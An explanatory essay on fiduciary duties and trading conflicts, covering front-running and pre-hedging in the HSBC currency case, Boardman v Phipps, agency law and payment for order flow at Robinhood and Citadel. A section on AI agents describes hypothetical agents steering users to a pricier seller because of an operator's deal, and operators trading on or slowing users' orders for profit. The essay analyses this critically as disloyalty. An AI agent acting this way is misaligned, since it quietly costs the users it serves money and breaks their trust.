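In May 2023, as Johnson was finishing his sentence, the Supreme Court held in an unrelated case, *Ciminelli v. United States*, that the right-to-control theory is not a valid basis for federal fraud liability (Perkins Coie, *Second Circuit Reverses Wire Fraud Conviction After Supreme Court’s Ciminelli Ruling*). Johnson then sought a writ of *coram nobis*, a rare remedy for a fundamental error in a closed case. The trial court refused, reasoning that the jury would have convicted him of misappropriation anyway.

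### Why the court had "grave doubt"

On 17 July 2025 the Second Circuit reversed that decision and ordered the trial court to grant the writ. Calabresi, who had also sat on the 2019 panel, wrote that the question was whether this jury had in fact convicted Johnson of misappropriation, not whether a jury could have. The government had to show that the invalid theory had not substantially influenced the verdict, and Calabresi found two serious weaknesses in the government's case.

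One was the relationship of trust. HSBC had promised in its sales presentation to act in Cairn's best interest, but had also told Cairn not to rely on the document, and the contract disclaimed any fiduciary relationship. Calabresi held that a court should presume that such a disclaimer is effective. A bank can still become a fiduciary, but only if the strongest evidence shows that it deliberately took on that role. The confidentiality agreement did not create the duty by itself.

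The other weakness was in proving misuse. A stock trader with inside information can stop trading, but a currency dealer has to keep buying and selling all day, and a dealer with a large fixing order has to use its knowledge of the order to fill it. Prosecutors therefore had to show that Johnson had used the information in a way that was not permitted. Cahill's testimony that he had traded normally made this harder, because it suggested that HSBC had used the information as dealers usually did. The same testimony had helped the right-to-control case, because Johnson had led Cairn to expect something better than normal.

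The right-to-control case was much simpler. Calabresi thought it indisputable that Johnson had led Cairn to believe HSBC would not intentionally ramp the fix, and he thought there was a strong inference that Johnson then ramped it. The jury was unlikely to have been unanimous on the harder theory when an easier one was available, so the court was in "grave doubt" that the error was harmless.

### What the reversal means for front-running

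The court accepted that prosecutors could bring a misappropriation case over a currency trade, and that a reasonable jury could possibly have convicted Johnson on that theory. The jury would have needed to find that he intentionally bought more pounds than HSBC could reasonably need to fill the order or hedge its own risk, and then pushed the price up against Cairn. The court did not hold that currency dealers may front-run their clients, or that Johnson had treated Cairn honestly.

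The opinion's description of the market gives dealers some support. Calabresi wrote that trading ahead is illegal front-running when a dealer acts as a retail client's agent for a commission, but that it is "explicitly not regulated" between principals when the dealer receives no commission. This was background to the decision, which depended on whether the jury had relied on an invalid theory. Hemstedt (2025), in *IOSCO Publishes Report on Pre-Hedging*, attributed the reversal largely to uncertainty about the rules for managing the risk of large trades. That uncertainty weakened the misappropriation case, but without *Ciminelli* the 2019 ruling would still have supported the conviction.

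### Present standards on pre-hedging

The main standard for currency dealers, the *FX Global Code*, is voluntary and dates from 2017, six years after the Cairn trade. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC), a forum of central banks and private firms, last updated it in December 2024. Under Principle 8, a dealer should tell its client whether it is acting as an agent or a principal, and both must agree to any change. Under Principle 11, only a principal may pre-hedge, and only to manage the risk of an expected order and with the aim of benefiting the client.

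The GFXC gives pre-hedging a narrower meaning than Calabresi did. Its *Commentary on Principle 11 and the role of pre-hedging* (2021) treats purchases made after a client has confirmed a fixing order as ordinary hedging, because the dealer already bears the risk of filling it. By this definition, pounds that HSBC bought after 1.56 p.m. to fill the confirmed part of Cairn's order were a hedge, and only purchases made before an order could have been pre-hedging.

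For confirmed fixing orders, Principle 10 allows a dealer to buy before, during and after the fixing window, but not to intentionally move the rate against the client. In one acceptable example, a bank buys small amounts through the morning because it doubts that the market can absorb the whole order at 11 a.m. In an unacceptable example, a client orders $5 billion against the yen at the 4 p.m. fix, and the dealer buys another $300 million for itself beforehand and sells it afterwards, solely to profit from the price move. Prosecutors made a very similar allegation about HSBC's surplus pounds.

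IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published recommendations on pre-hedging in November 2025. They cover all types of asset but are not binding, because each country decides whether to adopt them. Linklaters' *IOSCO finalises guidance on pre-hedging* summarises them. Dealers should pre-hedge only to manage a genuine risk and intending to benefit the client, and should try to minimise their effect on the market. They should disclose the practice, seek consent at the start of the relationship, and let clients withdraw it later. IOSCO consulted on limiting the amounts and on sharing the financial benefits with clients, but recommended neither.

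### Dealers and clients disagree

Dealers say that they would have to charge more for large trades without pre-hedging, and that some clients mislead them. Commerzbank told IOSCO that clients often split a trade into several parts without revealing the total, according to Global Trading's *‘Front-running’ still allowed under IOSCO pre-hedging recommendations, buyside says*. A dealer who fills the first part may lose money as the client's later trades move the price. US regulators have been sympathetic. Pham (2025) called pre-hedging a well-established way to manage risk in *Statement by Acting CFTC Chairman Caroline D. Pham On IOSCO Pre-Hedging Report*.

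Many clients doubt that pre-hedging benefits them. Boris Molls, who oversees trading for the BT pension scheme, told Global Trading that it is mostly "just another word for front-running" and that he would accept it only if the parties agreed its exact purpose in advance. In a survey of European asset managers, 92 per cent of respondents said pre-hedging could move the price against them, and over 80 per cent thought dealers should hedge only after winning the trade. Susquehanna, a market maker that wants a ban, sponsored the survey, and the number of respondents is undisclosed. IOSCO replied that very few clients had asked it for a ban.

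The clients' case is strongest when several dealers compete for an order. If four dealers each buy in advance, their combined purchases may raise the price even though three of them will never fill the order. Lambert (2025), in *The Last Look…*, doubted anyone could prove that those three had not expected to win. Any test of intention has this difficulty. GFXC acknowledged that intent exists in the dealer's mind and is hard to demonstrate, and that the benefits are hard to show even afterwards. Lambert suggested that the right to withdraw consent may therefore help clients more than the dealer's duty to act with good intentions, because a client can use it without proving anything.

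### Acting for the user or dealing with the user

Suppose a user asks a bank's AI agent to convert $1 million into pounds at the 3 p.m. fix. The bank should not buy pounds for itself first if it acts as the user's broker, but some early buying is normal if it acts as a dealer. The user's conversation with the agent could be the same in either case.

Cairn knew that HSBC was a dealer, and it had Rothschild to question the bank. An AI agent may combine the two roles by advising the user on how to make the trade and then passing the order to the bank that profits from it. The operator's terms might disclaim any duty to the user while the agent promises to find the best deal, much as HSBC's presentation combined assurances with disclaimers. Calabresi's reasoning would favour the written terms. But he was considering a contract between a bank and a large company with its own adviser, and a court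 might give less weight to terms a consumer accepted without reading. The FX Global Code does not cover the general public, so it would not settle the matter.

The code contains a useful model for agents with standing authority, such as permission to buy pounds whenever a user's balance runs low. Principle 10 asks a dealer to disclose more when it starts a client's trades itself, under a written agreement made in advance, than when the client places the orders. The dealer should explain its fees and how it carries out orders, and give the client enough information to judge the result, including, where possible, the time of each trade and the market rate at that moment.

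A user also needs to know the bank's role before describing the trade. Cairn feared that the information would move the market, so it withheld the exact amount and timing even from HSBC until the day of the order. A user may tell an AI agent both in the first message, before asking who will sell the pounds.

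## Profit that costs the client nothing: Boardman v Phipps

Cairn and the customers of Network Solutions probably paid more because another party profited from their requests. But a pending request can also produce a profit that costs the user nothing. Suppose an agent buys 50,000 shares for a user and pushes the price from $20.00 to $20.10. Once the buying stops, the price settles at $20.04. The agent's operator knows exactly when the buying will stop, so it borrows 5,000 shares, sells them at $20.10 just after the user's last purchase, and buys them back at $20.04. If its own trades don't affect the price, the operator makes $300 and the user still pays an average of $20.05 a share.

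In English law, a fiduciary who profits from their position must hand the profit to the principal, unless the principal gave fully informed consent. In the best-known example, *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against two men whose dealings had made money for everyone involved.

### The Lester & Harris shares

Charles Phipps left his estate in a trust, where trustees manage property for other people, called beneficiaries. The trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in Lester & Harris, a struggling textile company. The trustees were his elderly widow Ethel, his daughter, and an accountant named Fox. Tom Boardman was the trust's solicitor, and Tom Phipps, one of Charles's sons, was a beneficiary.

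In December 1956 Boardman and Phipps attended the company's annual meeting for the trust and tried and failed to get Phipps elected as a director. They decided that the best way to protect the trust's shares was to take control of the company. The trust could not do this itself because it had no spare money and its terms did not let it buy more shares. Fox also opposed the trust buying more. Boardman and Phipps therefore offered to buy the shares with their own money. In the House of Lords' *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), Viscount Dilhorne quoted Fox's evidence that he was "only too glad" at the prospect of friendly shareholders.

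The negotiations took about two years, according to Hicks in *Proprietary relief in Boardman v Phipps*. Boardman told the company's chairman that he was acting for the trust and obtained detailed trading accounts and information about the company's factories and its property in Australia. He and Phipps then took control, buying most of their shares at £4.50 each. They sold the unprofitable parts of the business and paid the proceeds to shareholders in two instalments. The second, in 1961, was about £2.88 a share, or £23,000 on the shares that had belonged to the trust.

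When Boardman then offered to buy the shares of John Phipps, Tom's brother, John began to question what the two men had done. He sued them in 1962 for five-eighteenths of their profit, the same fraction as his share of his father's estate. John did not accuse them of dishonesty. He won in all three courts, though only by three votes to two in the House of Lords.

### Why the judges disagreed

The majority relied on *Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver*, in which directors had bought shares that their company could not afford and had to give up the profit. By that reasoning, it did not matter that the trust could not have bought the Lester & Harris shares.

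Lord Cohen, one of the majority in *Boardman v Phipps*, accepted that information is not strictly property and that an agent who uses it is not always liable. But Boardman and Phipps had gained both the information and the chance to buy the shares by representing the trust. Boardman also had a possible conflict of interest. If the trustees had asked him whether to seek a court's permission to buy the shares, his own plan to buy them would have given him a reason to advise against it.

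Lord Upjohn, who dissented along with Viscount Dilhorne, thought this too unlikely to count as a conflict. The trustees did not want the shares, and he believed a court would have regarded buying more as putting more money into a bad investment. He also wrote that information is generally "not property at all". Robert Stevens, a legal scholar at Oxford, considers the dissent mistaken because the rule against profit is separate from the rule against conflicts of interest, so a fiduciary can break one without breaking the other.

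The two views could lead to different results for an AI agent. Suppose a user explains why she thinks a company is undervalued, buys its shares, and has no plans to trade them again. A month later the operator buys the same shares because of her analysis. This purchase is unlikely to have affected how the agent handled her order. On Upjohn's view the operator could probably keep its profit, but if the rules are separate it would have to hand the profit over.

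Fox's approval was not a defence for Boardman and Phipps either. Consent must be fully informed, and Ethel Phipps, who was over 80 and senile, was probably unable to give it.

John accepted that the two men deserved generous pay for their work, and the courts allowed them this payment, called an equitable allowance. Hicks found from the original case papers that the courts had also recognised a constructive trust, meaning the law treated the defendants as holding John's portion of the shares for him. John settled for money, but a claim to the asset itself can be worth more. If an agent used an improper $300 profit to buy cryptocurrency that tripled in value, the user might be able to claim all $900.

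### Temptation and the difficulty of proof

*Boardman* settled that a fiduciary can be liable despite acting honestly, causing no loss, benefiting the principal and earning the profit through personal work and investment (Wilde 2025, *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule*). The usual justification goes back to *Keech v Sandford* in 1726. A trustee who held a lease for a child asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused, so the trustee took the new lease himself. Lord King found no fraud but made him give it up. If trustees could keep such leases, they would have a reason not to try hard to renew them for their beneficiaries.

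The operator that made $300 has a similar temptation. If its agent buys the user's shares quickly, the price might reach $20.20 before falling back to $20.04. The operator would make $800 instead of $300, but the user would pay an average of $20.10 per share, or $2,500 more in total. The user might never find out why, because there can be good reasons to buy quickly. A rule that let the operator keep only harmless profits would still give it a reason to handle the order badly.

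Courts also find it hard to establish what would have happened if the fiduciary had behaved properly. The fiduciary often has the only evidence, as the Court of Appeal noted in *Murad v Al-Saraj*. This would be a serious problem with trading, where a user might have to prove a loss by estimating what the price would have been if the operator had behaved properly. The operator's profit is easier to measure, provided the user can get its trading records.

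### The objection that the rule is too harsh

Boardman and Phipps risked their own money to rescue a company that the trustees could not. They would have borne any loss on the shares they bought, yet John shared in the gain without risking anything more. A solicitor who knows the case might decline to rescue the next failing company, which would leave the beneficiaries worse off. An allowance for work and skill reduces this problem but does not necessarily compensate for the risk.

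In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered whether to soften the rule. Three men held senior positions at companies that were recovering assets for the family of a dead billionaire. While the companies were still negotiating a contract, the men disparaged them to the family, resigned, and took the work for themselves. According to Taylor Wessing's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025), they made a profit of $179 million. The trial judge let them keep a quarter for their work and skill, and ordered them to pay the remaining $134 million.

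The men argued that a fiduciary should not have to hand over a profit he could have made without breaking any duty, for example by resigning before he did anything disloyal and then winning the same contract. All seven judges rejected the appeal. Lord Briggs, whose judgment three others joined, wrote that the rule exists to deter fiduciaries from giving in to temptation. It deters them because the duty to pay is inevitable, and it would deter them less if they could escape by describing a lawful route to the same money. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025), he answered the charge that the rule is harsh by saying that courts can already grant an equitable allowance.

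According to Macfarlanes' *Supreme Court affirms test for account of profits*, Briggs saw an advantage in the allowance's unpredictability, because a tempted fiduciary cannot count on receiving it. Middleton and Graves (2025) report in *No causation defence for self interested fiduciaries* that he thought people who do not know the rule needed better training.

These answers are more persuasive when applied to the men in *Rukhadze*, who had acted in bad faith, than to Boardman. An honest person with a useful plan needs to know in advance how much he will be allowed to keep, so uncertainty discourages helpful fiduciaries as well as disloyal ones. The best reply is that he can ask for consent and agree on terms first. That was difficult for Boardman because one of the trustees he acted for was senile, but an AI agent can usually ask its user within seconds.

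Wilde criticises the court for neglecting the men's other argument. The trial judge had found that if the men had stayed loyal, they would probably have agreed to share the profits equally with the companies. They would then have kept about $90 million instead of $45 million. Wilde argues that what a fiduciary probably would have earned deserves more weight than what he could have earned. He adds that on this approach the men would still have lost the $90 million they were not entitled to.

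Stevens questioned the emphasis on deterrence, asking what rule Briggs would favour if it turned out not to change anyone's behaviour. This matters for AI because an agent has no savings to lose and may not respond to the threat of a lawsuit, though the people who write its instructions and receive its profits can. Even if deterrence failed completely, the user would still have a claim to money that someone had made by using her information.

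Under Briggs's test, the fiduciary must pay if the profit came "to a significant extent" from information or another advantage that came with the position. An operator that traded on a user's order could not avoid paying by showing that it might have predicted the order from public data. It would have to show that it had not relied on the order.

### The American rule and valid consent

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises US law on agents. It is not binding, but courts often follow it. Three of its sections are especially relevant.

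Section 8.02 forbids an agent to acquire a material benefit from a third party in connection with work done for the principal, or through the agent's position. It applies to an agent that sends a user's order to a seller in return for a secret commission. Section 8.05 forbids an agent to use the principal's property or confidential information, or to pass that information on, for the agent's own purposes or a third party's. It covers an agent that trades ahead of a user's order, one that tells a hedge fund about the order, and probably the operator that waited until the user had finished. None of these prohibitions requires the principal to show a loss.

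Section 8.06 sets the conditions under which consent makes such conduct acceptable. The agent must act in good faith and deal fairly with the principal. It must also disclose all material facts that it knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's decision, unless the principal already knows them or does not want to hear them. The consent must cover either a specific act or a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship.

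A clause that lets an operator use conversations "for business purposes" would probably fail this test if the operator relied on it to trade on users' orders. The operator would do better to tell the user that it wants to sell 5,000 shares when her purchase ends, expects to make about $300, and therefore has a reason to buy her shares too quickly. She could then refuse, accept, or ask for part of the profit. FINRA demands much less of a firm, since it accepts negative consent letters, which let the firm treat a customer's silence as agreement.

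### Bringing the duty to AI agents

Applying these rules to AI is difficult because software is not an agent in the legal sense. Riedl and Desai (2025) note in *AI Agents and the Law* that a human agent agrees to serve a principal and faces penalties for disloyalty, while a program does neither. They still use agency law to identify a problem that AI developers had neglected. In their example, a user asks an agent to find an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys the $450 one because its operator has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for within her budget and may never learn that she could have saved $25.

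Riedl and Desai argue that training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless does not prevent this, particularly if the model puts its operator's instructions above the user's. They propose training agents to be loyal to the user as well, except where that would break the law. This could stop an agent from choosing the $450 item, but it would not stop the operator from reading the user's order in its own records and trading on it through a separate account. The operator therefore needs a duty too.

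Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers already have such a duty, at least morally, when people use an assistant over a long period. The developer controls how the system behaves, users cannot check whether it serves them, and they come to rely on it. By designing the assistant to appear attentive to users' interests, the developer in effect undertakes to act for them. Lange places the same duties on any other company that controls how the system behaves.

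On this account, a company breaches its duty of loyalty as soon as a conflict of interest influences its decisions, even if nobody is harmed. Lange compares such a company to a trustee who invests the trust's money in a business from which she personally profits, and who is at fault even if the investment succeeds. The company must eliminate the conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict by keeping it from affecting decisions, and if that is impossible too, it must stop the activity. A brokerage could eliminate the conflict by no longer trading for itself, or try to neutralise it by keeping its traders away from users' orders.

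Lange's account has two weaknesses when applied to orders. It depends on a lasting relationship, so it might not protect someone who uses an agent once to buy 50,000 shares, although that order is as valuable to a front-runner as any other. It also assumes that a company's undertaking can bind it even if its terms of service disclaim any duty. Calabresi did nearly the opposite in the HSBC case, presuming that the bank's disclaimer was effective.

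A law could settle the matter. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) ask Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the developers and operators of AI agents, beginning with fields such as finance and healthcare. They place the duty on these parties rather than on the software because software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay a judgment. They also doubt that courts would impose the duty without a new law, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. The duty would apply only while an AI agent acts on a user's behalf, and only to the task the user delegated.

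The brief proposes four obligations:

- Developers and operators should disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees.
- They should not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- They should use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
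- They should obtain the user's express approval before certain high-stakes actions.

The obligation on data is the most relevant to pending requests, and it is as strict as the rule in *Boardman*. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare it to the rule that lawyers may not trade shares on a client's information, even if the client loses nothing. The obligation on steering is weaker because it depends on harm to the user. An operator could perhaps accept a commission for sending an order to a seller whose price was as good as any other, if it disclosed the arrangement.

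Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, proposed in June 2026, would also make liability depend on harm to the user. It would require companies that provide agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission, and would prohibit conduct that benefits the provider "to the detriment of the user". On a natural reading, the operator could keep its $300. If the operator had traded ahead of a user's order, the user would have to show that the price would otherwise have been lower. In August 2026 the bill was still a discussion draft, and its prospects in the Senate were uncertain.

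Companies might object that they cannot guarantee a model's loyalty because they do not fully understand how it works. Owens and Law (2026) reply in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* that this is a reason not to deploy the agent, rather than to leave it unregulated. A rule against profit also avoids part of the problem, because a court can make the operator surrender the money it earned from the user's order without knowing why the model bought shares quickly.

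### One developer, many users

Unlike a solicitor, a developer with millions of users cannot realistically refuse those whose interests conflict with an existing user's, and many users will want opposite things. Legal scholars Khan and Pozen raised related doubts about earlier proposals to make digital platforms fiduciaries, including whether anyone could enforce such duties at that scale. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

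The Restatement deals with part of the problem. If an agent acts for both buyer and seller, section 8.06 requires it to tell each that it also acts for the other, disclose the facts that would affect their decisions, and deal fairly with both. That rule does not cover Ana and Ben, the two customers who wanted the same shares, because they were not trading with each other. But section 8.05 would prevent a human agent from using Ana's confidential order to help Ben. Loyalty to Ben would not require the agent to tell him about the order, since section 8.11 excuses an agent from passing on facts when that would violate a superior duty to someone else.

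An agent cannot get the best result for two users who want something only one can have, such as the last seat on a flight, even if it keeps their information separate. The operator could serve whoever asked first and tell users about this policy in advance. It should not favor the user whose booking pays the operator a larger commission.

Profits that come from many users at once are harder to assign. An operator might learn from 200 small orders that demand for a share is rising, and make $1,000 by trading on the pattern after all the orders are complete. No single order produced the profit, and each user's equal share would be only $5, too little to justify a lawsuit. Genasci Smith and colleagues likewise expect private lawsuits to be inadequate, because an agent's disloyalty is usually invisible and costs each user little. A regulator could instead recover the whole $1,000 without calculating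 what each user lost.

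## Robinhood and payment for order flow

The *Restatement* forbids an agent to take a secret commission for sending a principal's business to a third party. US stockbrokers legally take similar commissions, as long as they disclose them. In payment for order flow, a market maker pays a broker for sending it customers' orders. The market maker is paying for the chance to trade with those customers before anyone else can, and it doesn't need to predict how any one order will affect the price. It usually gives the customers a slightly better price than the public market offers. Most of them are retail investors, who trade with their own savings. According to the CFA Institute, Vanda Research estimated that US retail investors traded $5.4 trillion of shares and exchange-traded funds in 2025.

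### Why market makers pay for small orders

US exchanges continuously publish the highest price at which someone will buy a share, called the bid, and the lowest price at which someone will sell it, called the offer. The gap between them is the spread. Market makers earn the spread but lose money to traders who know more than they do. If a hedge fund buys because it has worked out that the price is about to rise, the market maker has sold too cheaply. On an exchange, the market maker can't tell who placed an order, so it keeps the spread wide enough to cover these losses.

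Someone buying a few dozen shares rarely knows more than the market. A wholesaler, a market maker that fills retail brokers' orders away from the exchanges, therefore expects to lose little by trading with these customers. It can give part of the saving to the customer as price improvement, the amount by which the customer's price beats the best public quote, and part to the broker as payment for order flow.

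Suppose the bid for a share is $20.00 and the offer is $20.04. If the share is worth the midpoint, $20.02, a customer who buys at the offer pays 2 cents too much. The wholesaler expects to lose 0.4 cents of this to later price moves and wants 0.6 cents for its costs and profit. That leaves 1 cent to attract the order.

| Cents per share | Mostly to the customer | Mostly to the broker |
|---|---|---|
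| Expected loss to price moves | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wholesaler's costs and profit | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Price improvement | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Payment to the broker | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Price the customer pays | $20.032 | $20.038 |

The wholesaler earns the same under both arrangements. On 1,000 shares, the customer pays $6 more under the second, and the extra $6 goes to the broker. Both prices beat the public offer of $20.04, so a customer who checked would see a small saving.

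### What Robinhood negotiated

The two divisions in the table, 80/20 and 20/80, come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020). Robinhood opened to the public in 2015, charged no commissions, and had 9 million approved accounts by June 2019. In 2016 it began negotiating directly with wholesalers. Some of them warned that higher payments would leave less money for price improvement. At least one said that large brokers typically got four times as much price improvement for their customers as payment for themselves. Robinhood explicitly offered to accept less price improvement in return for higher payments, and agreed to roughly the reverse of that ratio. When one wholesaler later refused to keep paying the high rate and offered a lower one, Robinhood stopped sending it orders.

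In 2017 Robinhood built a program that sent each order to the wholesaler with the best record of price improvement in that stock over the previous 30 days. The program chose only among wholesalers that had agreed to pay Robinhood's rates. It could find the best price among them, but they were all paying Robinhood money that might have gone to the customer.

A US broker owes its customers a duty of best execution, which means seeking the most favourable terms reasonably available for their orders. The SEC traces this duty partly to the duty of loyalty in agency law. A broker doesn't have to examine every order separately, but it must regularly and rigorously review the prices its customers get. It may accept payment for order flow if it discloses the arrangements in quarterly reports and does not let the payments interfere with best execution. Robinhood had a committee that met at least monthly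 to monitor the prices its customers got, but until October 2018 the committee never compared them with other brokers' prices.

### What Robinhood told its customers

Before its launch, Robinhood listed payment for order flow on its website among the ways it expected to make money. The company removed the reference in December 2014, after a best-selling book had made the practice controversial. On a separate page, it described the revenue as "indirect" and "negligible", and promised to tell customers if that changed. Payment for order flow made up more than 80 per cent of Robinhood's revenue from 2015 to mid-2016.

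In 2016, Robinhood deleted its separate page about payment for order flow and kept no record of who had approved the deletion. It then added two smaller sources of income to its public explanation of how it made money, but left out these payments, which were its largest source. Training documents told customer service staff to "avoid" the subject, and staff did not mention the payments when they answered about 150 enquiries about the company's income. Robinhood did report the payments in its quarterly filings, and its customer agreement said that it "may" receive them, but the SEC still found the public explanations misleading.

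After press reports in autumn 2018, Robinhood added the payments to its explanation. It also claimed that its execution quality (the price, speed and likelihood of completion) matched or beat that of other major brokers. Employees were already finding that Robinhood's execution quality was worse by most measures. By March 2019, an internal analysis had concluded that for most orders of more than 100 shares, customers would have done better to pay another broker's commission of about $5. Compared with using a competitor, customers lost an average of over $15 on orders of more than 500 shares and over $23 on orders of more than 2,000. Robinhood kept the claim on its website until June 2019, when SEC examiners questioned it.

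The SEC calculated that customers lost $34.1 million on "certain" orders between October 2016 and June 2019, after subtracting the commissions that other brokers would have charged. This is probably not the net effect on all customers, because many who placed small orders must have saved money. In the example above, someone buying 100 shares would lose 60 cents of price improvement and save a $5 commission.

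Robinhood settled in December 2020 without admitting or denying the findings. It paid a $65 million penalty, nearly twice the estimated loss, and agreed to hire an independent consultant. The SEC did not ban or cap the payments. It found that Robinhood breached its duty of best execution by failing to check properly whether customers were getting good prices, so the SEC would have had a harder case against a broker that negotiated the same 20/80 split and reviewed it carefully.

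### Citadel Securities and the better price it could see

Wholesalers also have better information about prices than the customers they trade with. Citadel Securities, the wholesaler that handled about 35 per cent of US retail share trading by 2017, received a public feed combining the best quotes from all exchanges and bought faster feeds directly from some of them. In January 2017 the SEC settled a case about two algorithms that Citadel had used until early 2010 to exploit differences between the public and direct feeds (SEC, 2017).

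The FastFill algorithm acted when a direct feed showed a better price than the public one. For example, if a customer wanted to buy when the public offer was $10.01 but a direct feed showed shares offered at $10.00, FastFill sold to the customer at $10.01, often with a price improvement of less than the one-cent difference. In a small proportion of cases, it also tried to buy shares for Citadel at the better price.

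SmartProvide acted when a direct feed showed a worse price than the public quote, such as $10.02 when the public offer was $10.01, which could mean that the price was already rising. It then displayed a bid at a lower price, such as $10.00, for up to five seconds instead of filling the order at $10.01. About 18 per cent of the shares it handled traded at the lower price. Some of the remaining orders got a worse price than they would have without the wait.

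FastFill helped many larger orders because it filled the whole order at the public price, even when few shares were on offer there. But many smaller orders did worse, because the market had enough shares to fill them at the better price. Between June 2008 and January 2010, the two algorithms handled about 3.4 million orders, though this was only 0.6 per cent of Citadel's total. The feeds rarely disagreed, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) cited an industry study that found them identical 99.9 per cent of the time for most stocks.

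Citadel paid $5.2 million plus interest, along with a $16 million penalty. The $5.2 million comes to roughly $1.50 per order, which hardly any customer would have noticed. The SEC found a violation because Citadel had told brokers that a market order would trade at the best price "currently available in the marketplace". It did not find that a wholesaler must always give customers the best price it can see.

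### Sending the same order to six accounts

Brokers are difficult to compare using ordinary trading records, because their customers buy different shares at different times. Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades* by placing the same orders themselves. Between December 2021 and June 2022, the five economists placed about 85,000 orders, worth $16 million in total, through six accounts at five brokers.

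The experiment covered 128 stocks chosen to represent a range of prices, company sizes, volatility and ease of trading, plus ten popular or very large companies and some of each day's biggest movers on Robinhood. A program sent matching orders to the accounts at almost the same moment, in random sequence, and sold the shares about half an hour later. Most orders were for about $100, but tests with orders of up to $5,000 gave similar results.

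The researchers measured price improvement as a percentage of the spread. At 50 per cent, the customer trades at the midpoint and in effect pays nothing to trade. The round-trip cost is what an investor loses by buying and then selling, excluding commissions and any change in the midpoint.

| Account | Price improvement (% of spread) | Price improvement (cents per share) | Payment to broker (cents per share) | Round-trip cost |
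|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 47.2 | 7.84 | 0.099 | 0.07% |
| E*Trade | 36.1 | 5.60 | 0.180 | 0.20% |
| Fidelity | 35.8 | 6.54 | 0 | 0.23% |
| Robinhood | 26.8 | 4.44 | 0.215 | 0.31% |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | 19.5 | 3.56 | not available | 0.44% |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | 18.8 | 2.78 | 0 | 0.46% |

Buying and selling $100 of shares therefore cost 7 cents at TD Ameritrade and 46 cents at Interactive Brokers Pro, which also charged a commission. Payment for order flow explained little of this difference. Interactive Brokers Pro took no payments and had the worst prices. Robinhood received 0.116 cents a share more than TD Ameritrade, but its customers got 3.4 cents a share less in price improvement, about 29 times as much. Passing Robinhood's entire payment on to customers would have closed only about 6 per cent of the gap.

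The brokers' choice of wholesaler did not explain the gap either. The researchers requested records showing where each of their orders had gone. TD Ameritrade's price was better than Robinhood's by 22.5 per cent of the spread, whether the two brokers sent matching orders to different wholesalers or to the same one. Wholesalers were giving Robinhood's customers worse prices than TD Ameritrade's customers for the same shares at the same moment.

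The most likely reason that wholesalers give some brokers' customers worse prices is that they expect to profit less from trading with them. Interactive Brokers may attract better-informed traders, while Robinhood's customers may rush into the same stocks together, so that the price moves against the wholesaler that took the other side of their trades. The evidence is indirect because the researchers could not see each broker's full set of orders. But they found that the balance of buying and selling in the minute around a trade affected price improvement about as much as the choice of broker did. Wholesalers may also favour brokers that send more orders or send them more steadily, and some brokers may bargain for other things, such as better prices on options. If the main explanation is right, an ordinary customer can pay more because of how the broker's other customers trade.

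The experiment does not show that payment for order flow is harmless. A comparison between brokers can't detect an effect that is the same for all of them. A payment of 0.2 cents is small next to the sample's average spread of 17 cents, but some shares have a spread of just 1 cent. A customer buying one of those at the offer pays only half a cent more than the midpoint, and Robinhood's average payment would be about 43 per cent of that. Robinhood's negotiations in 2016 are also direct evidence that a broker can accept less price improvement for its customers in exchange for more income for itself, even if this was no longer the main difference between brokers by 2022.

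Customers had almost no way to discover these differences. Schwarz said in WashU Olin's *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing of stock trades* (2022) that the difference in costs "is huge, and nobody knows it". Wholesalers' public reports averaged all brokers together and omitted orders of fewer than 100 shares, although these had become the majority of trades on US exchanges.

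### Free trading and better prices

Defenders of payment for order flow credit it with making trading free. Robinhood launched without commissions in 2015, and the major brokers dropped theirs in 2019. Payments from wholesalers replace part of the lost income. Charging customers indirectly suits people who make small trades, since a $5 commission would take 5 per cent of a $100 purchase.

There is also good evidence that wholesalers beat the public quote. *Payment for Order Flow And Asset Choice* (Ernst and Spatt, 2022) found that retail share orders received meaningful price improvement. *The retail execution quality landscape* (Dyhrberg, Shkilko and Werner, 2025) found that wholesalers saved retail investors significant amounts, and that the largest wholesalers were the cheapest. MIT researchers Kothari and So reached a favourable conclusion about Robinhood's prices, but Robinhood had commissioned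 and paid for their work (Axios, *Payment for order flow isn't so bad, analysis finds*, 2021).

Thieullent (2026) argues in *Banning payment for order flow is an EU blunder the UK shouldn’t repeat* that critics confuse the incentive with the result. A broker that receives payments must still get its customers the best outcome, and regulators can punish it if it doesn't. Thieullent, who runs a trading technology company, adds that the payments encourage market makers to trade less popular shares. The Robinhood case weakens the argument about regulators, because Robinhood was under the same duty and its customers still overpaid for almost three years before it withdrew its claim about prices.

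### Weaker public prices

Critics object to the conflict of interest and to measuring customers' gains against the public quote. Wholesalers may worsen that quote by taking uninformed orders away from the exchanges, where market makers then widen their spreads. Dual traders can reduce market depth for the same reason. Suppose wider spreads move the public offer in the earlier example from $20.035 to $20.04. A customer who pays $20.032 appears to save 0.8 cents, but would have saved only 0.3 cents against the original offer.

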